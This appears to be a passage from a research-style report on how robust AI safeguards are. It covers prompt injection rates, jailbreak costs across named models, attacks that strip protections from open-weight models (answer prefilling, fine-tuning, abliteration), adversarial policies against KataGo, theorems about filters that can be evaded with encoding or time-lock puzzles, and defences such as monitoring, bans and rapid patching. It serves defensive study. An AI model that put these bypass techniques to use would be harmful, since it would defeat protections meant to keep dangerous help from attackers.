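| Claude Opus 4.5, browsing, with improved safeguards | Anthropic's adaptive attacker | Each attack | 1.4% |

Much of the difference from the academic results comes from the models. Zhang's team tested a model with 8 billion parameters, while the products use far larger ones that companies have trained specifically to resist injection. The safeguards around the model also help. Anthropic's improved safeguards for Opus 4.5 stopped more than four-fifths of the attacks that had worked on the model alone.

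The attacks also differ. Gray Swan tested GPT-6 Astra with 1,810 fixed attacks, while Zhang's attacker revised each page to get past the specific defence being tested.

OpenAI's test has a similar limitation. GPT-Red also generates the attacks used in training, so a high score partly shows that the model has learned to resist GPT-Red. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the attack success rate fell about 18-fold in that test but only about threefold on Gray Swan's benchmark. If Astra's 0.21 percent rate from OpenAI's test applied to each of 15 independent attempts, about 3 percent of scenarios would have at least one successful attack, but Gray Swan measured 8.5 percent. The training seems to help against other people's attacks, but less than OpenAI's figure suggests.

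The success rate also depends on what counts as a success. One contest behind Gray Swan's benchmark drew 464 people, who made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reports that participants broke every model. About 3 percent of attempts (8,648) succeeded, but a success required the agent both to take the harmful action and to hide it from the user. An attacker who only wants the tax return may not care whether the user finds out.

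The table also doesn't reliably show which company is ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic may have used different versions of Gray Swan's benchmark, which changes as new contests supply new attacks. Gray Swan was publishing results from version 2.0 by December 2026. Comparisons within one company's tests are more reliable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, says that Mythos 5.1 did better on the external benchmark than any earlier Anthropic model. Some companies publish no results to compare, and VentureBeat found no injection results from Google.

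No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, the best result so far, but the true attack success rate could still be as high as 2.3 percent. At that rate, an attacker whose web page reached 10,000 agents could take over about 230 of them.

### Whether it can be fixed

In December 2025 the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating prompt injection as a new form of SQL injection. It said that a language model doesn't separate instructions from data, so there may never be a complete fix like the one databases have. It advised developers to use ordinary code to limit what a system can do, and to accept that some uses may be too risky for a language model.

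In the same month, OpenAI also admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. It compared the problem to scams and social engineering, which people have learned to limit but not eliminate.

The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), published a month earlier, noted that attack success rates were already falling. They have fallen much further since, and companies now sound more confident. OpenAI has retired two of its older injection tests because recent models do too well on them for the scores to be informative. Astra succeeded 99.99 percent of the time in upholding the developer's instructions against a hostile user, a result OpenAI describes as saturated.

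But neither the agency nor the company based its judgement on how often attacks were succeeding in 2025. The NCSC's argument is about how language models process text, which training hasn't changed. Better training can make successful injections rare enough for many uses, such as summarising news or comparing prices. An assistant that has access to tax returns and can write to strangers also needs limits that still work after an injection succeeds.

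## Models and uses that existing defences do not cover

Someone who wants help with a weapon or a cyberattack can choose which model to use, whereas a prompt injection has to work on whichever assistant the victim uses. One company's safeguards therefore do little to protect the public if another company's model is just as capable and much easier to break.

Defences against the known kinds of jailbreak exist for models that companies run on their own computers, and some developers use them. But in FAR.AI's July 2026 test, two of the four leading companies had left large gaps. Timm and colleagues tested only closed models, so their finding that every weakness has a known remedy doesn't extend to models that anyone can download.

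Existing defences can also take a long time to put into use. Anthropic first deployed its Constitutional Classifiers in May 2025, and OpenAI first deployed its layered defences in July 2025. Timm and colleagues attribute the strong 2026 results to more than a year of work since then. A developer starting today can read about the methods but would still have to build and test its own version.

### The lowest price

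If several models can give the same help, an attacker's cost is the lowest of their individual costs:

cost to the attacker = min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

On FAR.AI's averages, a universal jailbreak costs $58 for Grok 4.5, $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and at least about $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Treating the four as equally capable, the lowest price would respond to improvements as follows:

| Change | Lowest price |
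|---|---|
| None | $58 |
| Fable 5 becomes a thousand times more expensive to break | $58 |
| Grok becomes as hard to break as the two strongest models | $278 |
| Grok and Gemini both do | More than $14,000 |

The attacker doesn't need to know in advance which model is weakest. An attacker who split the money equally among all four would spend no more than about $232 on average before breaking one of them, since a quarter of it would go on Grok, the weakest. FAR.AI also publishes the ranking, so an attacker can look it up.

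According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, some attackers who try several models will give up or attract attention before they find one that helps. Protection can also be uneven within a single model, and the lowest price of a jailbreak differs between subjects. For example, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology, although that model was the cheapest to break overall.

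Attackers can also use models other than these four. To write realistic dangerous requests for the test, FAR.AI's researchers used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. They also used open-weight models to rate the requests, because closed models often refused. An attacker whose request is refused by a closed model could likewise switch to an open-weight one.

### The DeepSeek and Kimi tests

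FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model refused every harmful request when asked directly. The requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The researchers then tried three kinds of attack that needed little expertise.

| Attack | Attacker's time | Share of requests on which it worked |
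|---|---|---|
| A published jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model, unchanged | About 15 minutes | 100% |
| A false claim of special authority | About 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Writing the opening of the model's answer | About 150 minutes | 99.6% |

Every attack succeeded at least 98 percent of the time in every domain. A rate of 99.6 percent requires at least 223 attempts, so these results don't come from a few lucky prompts. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

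The researchers ran the attacks through DeepSeek's online service, where the company could have filtered requests and answers. The results therefore mostly show that DeepSeek failed to use existing defences. The published jailbreak is the clearest case, because it had circulated on social media as an attack on the earlier model and DeepSeek had not blocked it.

In November FAR.AI published a similar test of Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, report that the model gave harmful help on 0.3 percent of direct requests. When they started the model's answer with the same short text each time, the rate rose to as much as 99.4 percent, and the attack worked in every domain they tested.

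These tests don't give a figure comparable to the leaderboard's price, because FAR.AI chose particular attacks instead of searching at random. Even so, a method that works on nearly every request is a universal jailbreak by any definition in use. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro is capable enough for an attacker's purpose, the attacker needs as little as about 15 minutes of work plus the charges for using the model, including for biology.

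### What happens to filters when the weights are public

A closed model runs on the company's computers, along with the company's filters. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets its parameters and decides what other software to run with it. The developer may publish a classifier alongside the model, but an attacker has no reason to run it. An attacker can also leave out probes, which read the model's internal state.

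AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) lists other protections that a developer loses when it releases a model's weights. The developer can't monitor how people use their copies, ban a user, or withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. It can release a corrected version, but attackers can keep the old one. A published jailbreak therefore works for as long as anyone keeps a copy of the vulnerable version.

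Refusal training does survive the download, because it changed the parameters themselves. But someone with the parameters has several ways around it:

- They can write the start of the answer, as in FAR.AI's tests. A language model continues whatever text it has, and after an opening that already complies, a refusal becomes much less likely. A company can forbid this on its own service but not on someone else's computer.
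- They can train the model further on examples of compliance.
- They can find the part of the internal calculation that produces refusals and suppress it, which people call abliteration.

*Guardrails Under Test* (July 2026), from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy, concludes that attackers can probably remove the safeguards from every open-weight model. It recommends that developers test how well a model resists abliteration before releasing it.

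Few people can run the largest of these models at home. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters, which would take up 1.5 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each. Many users therefore rent access from a hosting company, which could run filters. The Combating Terrorism Center wants such companies to have legal or contractual obligations, but at present they have commercial reasons to avoid refusals. An advertisement from the hosting company Fireworks AI, *DeepSeek V4 Pro is Redefining Security Agent Economics*, presents zero refusals in 840 security tasks as a selling point. Many of the company's customers presumably want to test their own software, and refusals would hinder that.

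Closed models can have a related gap if the company lets customers train private versions. In *Illusory Safety* (2025), FAR.AI reported that such training could make models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google comply with harmful requests. The models it tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, are now old. The company also still runs the customized model, so it can inspect the training examples and keep filtering the answers, which it can't do when people download the weights.

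### Leaving dangerous material out of training

If safeguards are easy to remove, a developer can try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material at all. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out text related to biological threats, and found no loss of unrelated abilities. To simulate an attack, they then trained the models on the missing subject, using up to 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this far better than models given protective training after their initial training.

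This is the best evidence that an open-weight model can have a lasting safeguard. However, the models could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt, so an attacker with the right documents, or an agent that can search for them, could supply some of what the filtering removed. The models were also hundreds of times smaller than the leading open ones, and a much more capable model might work out some of the missing material from ordinary science.

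Moonshot tried something similar with hacking, removing cyber-related material from the training data and exercises for K3.1 Pro while keeping general coding. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

Moonshot's cuts to the model's hacking skills had a small effect. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81 percent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained without the cuts. The previous model, K3, had solved 33.3 percent, so the released model was still more than twice as successful, presumably because exploiting a flaw depends heavily on ordinary programming skill.

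Even the small effect is uncertain. The three scores, and the 85.7 percent that Moonshot reports for a DeepSeek model, each match a whole number of tasks out of 21. If the test was that small, the cuts made a difference of two tasks, which could easily be chance. It also wasn't a clean test of filtering data from the start of training, since K3.1 Pro was built by training K3 further and would have kept much of what K3 already knew.

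Filtering training data probably works better in biology than in programming. Some of the dangerous knowledge in biology is in specialised papers that a developer can leave out, but a developer who wants to sell a coding model has to include programming.

The other approach is to train a model so that further training can't easily undo its safeguards. Qi, Wei, Carlini and colleagues re-tested two such methods in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) and found that small changes to the attacker's training procedure defeated protection that had looked durable in the designers' tests. Earlier defences had the same problem with adaptive attacks, but here the attacker can work undetected for months. Tamper resistance may still make attacks harder for unskilled attackers, but there is little reason yet to rely on it.

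### Comparing open and closed models

On 1 December 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index that ranks both kinds of model. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes it as combining five evaluations. Four are public, and the company developed the fifth to test whether models still refuse when attacked with common techniques.

The index tests closed models through their developers' own services, with whatever filters those have, and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. This is the right comparison for judging misuse because it reproduces what an attacker would face, even though the developers of open models may supply good filters. If anything, it makes open models look safer than they are, since a determined attacker would also remove their refusal training.

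A single score can still mislead, because it combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones, and gives refusals more weight. Suppose the score were an average in which refusals counted twice as much. A model that refused 90 percent of harmful requests and answered 60 percent of harmless ones would score 80. A model that refused only 75 percent of harmful requests but answered 90 percent of harmless ones would also score 80. Readers worried about misuse therefore need the refusal rate for harmful requests separately.

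The first version covers harms that nearly everyone condemns, including weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and child abuse. It leaves out bias, manipulation and political preference, where people disagree about the right answer, and privacy, where the answer depends on context. Artificial Analysis has left malicious tool use, leaks of personal or training data, model theft, non-consensual sexual images and more sophisticated attack techniques for later versions. A high score is therefore evidence that a model resists common attacks on some subjects in conversation, but only weak evidence about adaptive attacks or agents.

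### Whether weaker models matter less

A jailbroken model can't help with tasks beyond its abilities. If the easily broken models are also much less capable, judging the danger by the lowest price of a jailbreak overstates it. The relevant price for a project is the lowest one among the models capable enough to help with it. For a project that needs the newest abilities, the safeguards of the leading closed models may still set that price.

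Evidence available in July 2026 gave this reply good support. The US and UK institutes tested Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. NIST reports that it completed 17 steps on average, while the best US models completed 28.5. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2 percent overall in the same assessment, while the leading US models averaged 76.2 percent. But K3's safeguards allowed it to help develop attacks, so users could make use of the ability it had.

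Open-weight models can score far below the leading closed models while being only a few months behind them. Also in July, AISI compared two other open-weight models with older closed ones and put them four to seven months behind in cyber ability. For open models released in the first nine months of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The leading closed models had improved very quickly in April 2026, so models a few months behind were much less capable.

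By December an open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had caught up with the closed models of June. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than before. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5. Faisal (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that the institute had switched off Mythos 5's safeguards, while K3.1 Pro ran as released and refused nothing. K3.1 Pro might well have been more useful to an outsider, who would have to get past Mythos 5's safeguards.

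The gap may be even smaller on general ability. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that K3.1 Pro scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a broad index of intelligence tests. Moonshot acknowledges that K3.1 Pro is still behind the best closed models at exploiting software.

Open models can also be much cheaper to run. On tasks that both models could solve every time, AISI calculates that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek-V4-Pro $0.28. An attacker could make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help with tasks that DeepSeek solves only occasionally, but not with tasks it can't solve at all.

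Strong safeguards on the best closed models can keep the newest abilities from most attackers for several months. That delay is valuable in cybersecurity because defenders can use the better models to find and repair flaws before attackers have similar ones.

The delay before open-weight models catch up with closed ones matters less when an attacker needs only a fixed amount of help. The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that leading models already outperformed PhD-level experts at solving problems in laboratory work, and estimated that open models were generally four to eight months behind closed ones. Cyber tests can't establish the gap in biology, but if it is similar, open-weight models reached that level during 2026, and better filters on newer closed models won't take that help away.

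## Whether better models will close the gap, and what theory rules out

Some of these gaps would close by themselves if models became harder to attack as they became more capable. But greater capability can also help the attacker, because a more capable model can decode a more elaborate disguise. Davies recalls that people once hoped a smarter model would understand its situation well enough that nobody could get harmful help from it. That hope was reasonable, because many jailbreaks work only if the model misjudges what the user wants.

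### Capability and resistance to attack

The best-known evidence comes from a contest that Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute held in March and April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models, working as agents, to break their rules. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, and no model resisted them all. Using attacks from this contest, the UK AI Security Institute found that capability explains only about 10 percent of the differences in resistance (R² = 0.097, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.31).

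A later contest on 13 models gave almost the same correlation. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that it was not statistically significant. With so few models, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.29 to 0.74, so the true correlation could be strong or even negative.

Capability may therefore make some difference, but the contests show that it is a poor predictor of how well a particular model resists attack. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around 85 percent on GPQA, the science test that the institute had used, yet attacks succeeded 8.5 percent of the time on Gemini and 4.8 percent on Kimi. Within the Claude family, the more capable models were harder to attack, with success rates of 1.3 percent for the small Haiku 4.5, 1.0 percent for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5 percent for Opus 4.5.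 Those models probably had similar safety training, which may matter more than capability.

Newer models show the same weak trend. *AgentPerturb* (2026) measured how much agents' scores fell under controlled disturbances. More capable models tended to lose less, but the losses of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash differed more than tenfold on one of the two benchmarks, even though the models are one point apart on a capability index.

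A newer model can also be easier to attack than the one it replaces. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two kinds of automated jailbreak on three Claude models, with 7,826 harmful requests each. The attacks succeeded 5.76 percent of the time on Opus 4.8, 2.72 percent on Fable 5 and 8.19 percent on the later Fable 5.1. Most of the increase between the two Fable models came from attacks that rewrote the request once, in more persuasive terms. Their success rate rose from 0.42 to 7.63 percent. However, Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may have been more persuasive, so the results are stronger evidence that progress isn't automatic than that Fable 5.1 is easier to attack than Fable 5.

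*Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (FAR.AI, 2024) separates the effect of size from other differences by testing a family of small open models that share a design and training data. The models did simple tasks such as recognising spam, and the attacks added ten tokens to the end of each text. Without training against attacks, larger models resisted slightly better on average, but chance differences between training runs could outweigh the benefit of doubling a model's size, and sometimes even of increasing it tenfold.

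Size mattered much more once the models had adversarial training. Larger models needed fewer rounds of it and ended up more resistant. After ten rounds, a stronger version of the attack used in training still worked on film reviews about half the time against the smaller models, but less than 20 percent of the time against the larger ones. Only the larger models gained some resistance to a different kind of attack.

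The accompanying paper, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), found that attackers gained more than defenders when both doubled their computing power. But adversarial training worked better on larger models, so the paper suggests the advantage could eventually pass to defenders. The models it tested were tiny by current standards, which makes this forecast speculative. The results of the later contests fit well with its finding that size makes safety training more effective but doesn't replace it.

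*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) gives more reason for optimism. It gave 21 models worked examples, some with deliberately wrong answers. Among models that could do the task at all, those with greater capacity tolerated more wrong examples. That is a real benefit of scale, but randomly inserted wrong answers are a much weaker test than an attacker who adapts to the model.

### Longer reasoning as a defence

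A model can also use more computing power by reasoning for longer before it answers. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested this on the company's o1-preview and o1-mini, without training the models against the attacks. In one test, they planted a message meant to make the model answer "42" to a sum. In another, they gave it a web page containing instructions to output a particular word. As the models reasoned for longer, the attack success rate fell towards zero in most settings.

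Longer reasoning helped much less with requests for harmful information. A program that revised its requests after each failure usually succeeded within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this mainly to ambiguity. The program removed signs of bad intent until answering no longer clearly broke the rules, but the grader still counted the answer as harmful. The ambiguity is a fair defence of the model's reasoning, but the attacker still gets the information.

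Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview without knowing how long it would reason. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning settings, about 16 at the middle three, and 22.6 at the highest. Each average is based on only 20 successful attacks, so the small differences among the middle settings mean little. Longer reasoning roughly doubled the number of attempts needed, which is useful but far from a solution.

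Later work confirmed both halves of this result. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested 12 open models. When they raised the limit on reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens, one model, QwQ-32B, went from ignoring about 35 percent of planted instructions to ignoring about 75 percent. Longer reasoning made little difference for directly harmful requests.

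They also found a danger that the OpenAI experiments had not covered. If an attacker can read the reasoning, a longer chain gives the model more chances to write something harmful or secret in it. If each token has an independent chance p of doing so, the chance over L tokens is

1 − (1 − p)^L

If p is one in 10,000, the chance is about 1 percent for 100 tokens and 80 percent for 16,000. In the prompt-injection test, the share of cases in which one model's reasoning stayed clean fell from about 90 percent to below 20 percent. This may do no harm in a chatbot that hides its reasoning, but it matters more for open-weight models, whose users can read all the reasoning, and for agents that use tools while they reason.

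Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) offer an explanation for the poor results on harmful requests in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*. They trained a probe on the internal state of four open models at the first token of reasoning. The probe predicted whether the model would eventually refuse, with a balanced accuracy of 76 to 88 percent. Once a model had written the first fifth of its reasoning, the outcome rarely changed. Turning reasoning on changed the usual outcome for at most 30 percent of prompts. With reasoning on, each model either gave fewer harmful answers or refused fewer harmless requests, but none did both.

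*RAPO* (2026) found that models spent a larger share of their reasoning on safety when they refused than when a jailbreak worked (27.9 against 15.7 percent on one set of attacks). This could mean that thinking about safety leads to refusal. But if the outcome is largely settled at the start, a model that is going to refuse will also write more about safety, and training it to do so might change little.

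Models can probably learn to use reasoning better than this. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra computing helps more when training has already made a model resistant, though it mostly tested small models that read images. The four models that Ri and colleagues tested were also small, so much larger commercial models may deliberate more. For now, longer reasoning seems to be a good defence when the rule is clear, as in many prompt injections, but a poor one when the model must judge whether a request is harmful.

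### A superhuman Go program that amateurs could beat

Language models might still be too weak for greater capability to make them resistant to attack. Researchers can test a system that is already far better than people in Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest public Go program. They trained an opponent to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, using less than 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo itself. The attacker could query KataGo's network but not see its parameters.

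Researchers first trained an attacker that got KataGo, a Go program, to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. They blocked this with a simple rule and trained a second attacker. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring, because KataGo didn't detect the danger in time. This attacker won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, although it lost to human amateurs. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat several other leading programs.

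More search didn't protect KataGo either. It chooses a move by searching possible continuations, and with only a few thousand search steps per move it plays much better than any person. With 10 million steps per move, it still lost 72 percent of its games against the attack.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), by much of the same team, tests three defences. For the first, KataGo's developer had added examples of the ring attack to the program's training. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. For the third, they built a Go program on a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, in case KataGo's older design caused the vulnerability.

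| Program attacked | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in December 2023, trained on examples | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo in May 2024, trained on more examples | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds, same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| After nine rounds, last attacker from the rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
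| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All three programs lost to newly trained attackers, mostly through variations on the ring. A beginner can learn to avoid every variation, but the programs seem to have learned only the particular shapes they had seen. One new attacker also found an unrelated trick that got KataGo to give away two stones for nothing. This attacker won 91 percent of games when KataGo used 512 search steps.

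The defended programs almost always beat the attackers they had trained against, and the drop from 81 to 4 percent shows that an attack that takes little computing can fail against a program that searches more deeply. Tseng and colleagues think a Go program could become fully resistant if it trained against a large enough variety of attacks, but finding those attacks would take a lot of computing. During the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defender.

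Go should be an easy case for a defender. The rules are exact, the attacker has few legal moves, and a program loses nothing by avoiding a trap, whereas a chatbot that refuses too much annoys its users. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that high average ability doesn't by itself make a system resistant to attack. They are weaker evidence of how hard it is to attack a commercial chatbot, because the Go attacker could practise against a frozen copy of the program indefinitely. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can do the same.

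### Rare behaviour that a long prompt can bring back

Some researchers have tried to prove that no amount of training or filtering can be enough. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, consider behaviour that training has made rare but has not removed. They describe the model as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

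P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P is the probability the model gives to any text, P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities under the bad and good parts, and α is the weight of the bad part. The proof assumes that the two parts remain distinguishable as a text gets longer. On average, each further sentence typical of the bad part must raise the odds in favour of that part by a factor of e^β.

An attacker can then fill the prompt with such sentences until the bad part dominates the answer. The number needed is roughly

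n ≈ (1/β) × [ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε)]

where ε is the remaining weight of the good part. If α is one in a million and each sentence doubles the odds, 20 sentences bring the two parts level and 27 give the bad part a weight of 99 percent. Training that makes the behaviour another thousand times rarer adds only about ten sentences. The attack fails for every length only if α is exactly zero.

Real attacks show a similar pattern. In Zaremba's experiments, attacks succeeded more often when the prompt contained more examples of the behaviour the attacker wanted. But at any fixed prompt length, letting the model reason for longer reduced the attacks' success rate on arithmetic tasks towards zero.

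The theorem covers only the model, but a company can also limit the length of prompts and add a filter, which may easily recognise a prompt full of harmful sentences. The assumption about the two parts may also fail. The proof treats the prompt and answer as one continuous text, but if training teaches a model to treat the user's words as somebody else's, harmful sentences in the prompt needn't make a harmful answer more likely. The result is therefore a good reason not to rely on training alone, especially for open-weight models, but it is only weak evidence that a protected chatbot must fail.

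### Answers that a filter cannot judge

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) considers filters that try to block text because of what it means. It starts from a classic theorem of computer science, which says that no program can correctly decide whether every other program will behave in a given way. A filter therefore can't identify every harmful piece of code. In practice this matters little, because a company can block any code its filter can't judge, although this will block some harmless code too.

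Their second argument assumes that the model can follow instructions for a reversible code and that the user can decode the answer. Any harmful text can then appear as some other string of characters. A filter that checks only the answer would have to block practically every string, because some code could turn almost any string into something harmful.

Deployed systems can weaken both assumptions. A classifier that reads the question along with the answer will often see the instructions for encoding the answer. Even if the user and model share a secret key, the filter can refuse text it can't read, and a monitor may catch the harmful content in the model's reasoning before the model encodes it. These measures make coded answers harder to get, but nobody has proved that they block every code.

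The third argument is harder to answer. If a forbidden task can be split into questions that are each acceptable, a user who knows how to combine the answers can ask them in separate conversations. A filter that checks one conversation at a time then has nothing to block. A company can link the questions if they come from one account, but not if the user spreads them over several companies' models. It can ban the user only after recognising the pattern, and many honest researchers ask similar sets of questions. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat this as a computer security problem, for example by controlling who has access to what, instead of expecting a better filter to solve it.

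### Filters weaker than the model they guard

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) examines filters that use less computing than the main model, as most do to save money. The paper's argument relies on time-lock puzzles, which take a set amount of computing to solve. Cryptographers believe nobody can solve them much faster. An attacker can hide a harmful request in a puzzle that the main model has time to solve but the filter doesn't. The attacker can also conceal the puzzle in the wording of an innocent-looking message, so a filter can't stop the attack just by blocking gibberish.

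If certain unproven but widely accepted assumptions in cryptography hold, there are models for which no filter faster than the model can reliably separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. A related result about filters on outputs also depends on such assumptions.

The phrase "there are models" limits the theorem, which doesn't show that any chatbot now on sale can solve such puzzles without help. The theorem also covers only filters outside the model, and it doesn't apply to a probe that reads the model's internal state or a monitor with as much computing power as the model. A time-lock puzzle only delays the filter, so a company that stores conversations can solve the puzzle later and ban the account, although by then the user has the answer.

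This theorem is probably the most useful of the three to designers, since it identifies a specific way of saving resources that can make a defence fail. The UK institute warned about a simpler version of the same problem, in which a weaker monitor can't understand a code.

### What the proofs leave open about cost

An impossibility proof usually shows that a successful input exists, or that someone could construct one under certain assumptions. It seldom shows how hard that input is to find in a real system. Every email account also has an input that opens it, the password, but the account can still be secure if guessing the password takes far more attempts than the company allows.

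Wang and colleagues make the same distinction about Go. They say KataGo must have weaknesses because perfect play is out of reach, but that these weaknesses "could be quite hard to find". In their experiments, though, some were fairly easy to find. Theory therefore can't settle whether a system's remaining weaknesses are hard enough to find that they can be ignored, so this has to be tested.

Tests give the optimists a good case on commercial chatbots. Companies' targeted investment has already produced the roughly 40-fold rise in expert effort that the UK institute measured, and FAR.AI's fixed attacks failed against the two strongest models. Older attacks have also become much less effective. In Franco's tests, fixed disguises such as ciphers and role-play worked in at most 0.2 percent of attempts on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

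The same tests show why the cost may not keep rising. In nearly all of Franco's successful jailbreaks, an AI model rewrote the requests without a human expert, and most needed only one or two revisions. The attacking models were open-weight and had 27 to 32 billion parameters, small enough to run on a local computer. Developers can use the same models to find weaknesses first, but only if they keep paying for that work.

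## Managing attacks that still succeed: monitoring, patching and disclosure

A company that keeps testing its models will find many of their weaknesses first, but attackers will still find some. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, argue in *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs* (2024) that a company can keep misuse in check even if people can jailbreak its models. The model runs on the company's computers, so staff can examine what people ask, close accounts and change the safeguards. An attacker therefore has to beat the model and then go unnoticed for as long as the project takes. (This doesn't work for open-weight models, which no developer can patch after release.)

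### Detecting and banning attackers

Monitoring after the fact can be more thorough than filtering because nobody is waiting for an answer. A slow, expensive model can process weeks of one customer's conversations and may detect a harmful project whose individual questions looked harmless. This requires keeping records of the conversations. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring customer data to be kept for 30 days so that it could study jailbreaks, a change it says "carries real costs for us with customers".

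The effect of a ban depends on how often the attacker needs to use the model. Suppose that monitoring has an independent 5 percent chance of catching each successful use of a jailbreak, and that the company closes the account each time it catches one.

| Successful uses the attacker needs | Chance that monitoring misses all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 100 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | Practically zero |

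Even weak monitoring will stop someone who needs the model's help with a thousand break-ins, at least if they use a single account, but it does almost nothing against someone who needs only one set of instructions. Better detection may not help either, because closing the account doesn't take back instructions the person already has. For this reason, Greenblatt and Shlegeris treat large-scale cybercrime and bioterrorism as separate problems. When one success could cause grave harm, monitoring has to catch the attacker during the failed attempts before it.

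A company can realistically notice attackers who search for a working method themselves. FAR.AI estimates that someone combining known techniques at random would have to try at least 333 combinations on average before one worked against the strongest models, and each failure gives the company a chance to notice. But someone who gets a finished method from another person may never fail, and an attacker can also practise on a different model first.

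Bans also depend on accounts being hard to replace. At a 5 percent detection rate, an attacker would lose about 50 accounts over a thousand uses. The companies that Anthropic accused of copying Claude had used about 24,000 accounts.

### Vetting users

A company can check who its customers are before giving them access to the most dangerous abilities. Anthropic did this when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic. It released Fable 5 to everyone with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work.

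Fable 5 also blocks much of what professional security testers do, such as breaking into a client's network with permission, because a criminal could make the same request. Anthropic expects to keep blocking this work until it has better ways to give access only to people it can trust.

Vetting fails if the company can't establish who a customer is, if an approved customer turns dishonest, or if a thief gets the customer's password. It also tends to favour large organisations over independent researchers, who may need the same abilities for honest work but find it harder to prove who they are.

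### Patching quickly

A company can also repair its safeguards after seeing an attack. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues tested how few examples this takes. They took one example of each kind of jailbreak, had a language model write many variations on it, and trained an input classifier on the results. This cut the success rate by a factor of more than 240 for attacks of the same kinds, and by a factor of more than 15 for attacks less like the examples. If 48 percent of each group had worked before the patch, less than 0.2 percent of the first group and 3.2 percent of the second would work after it.

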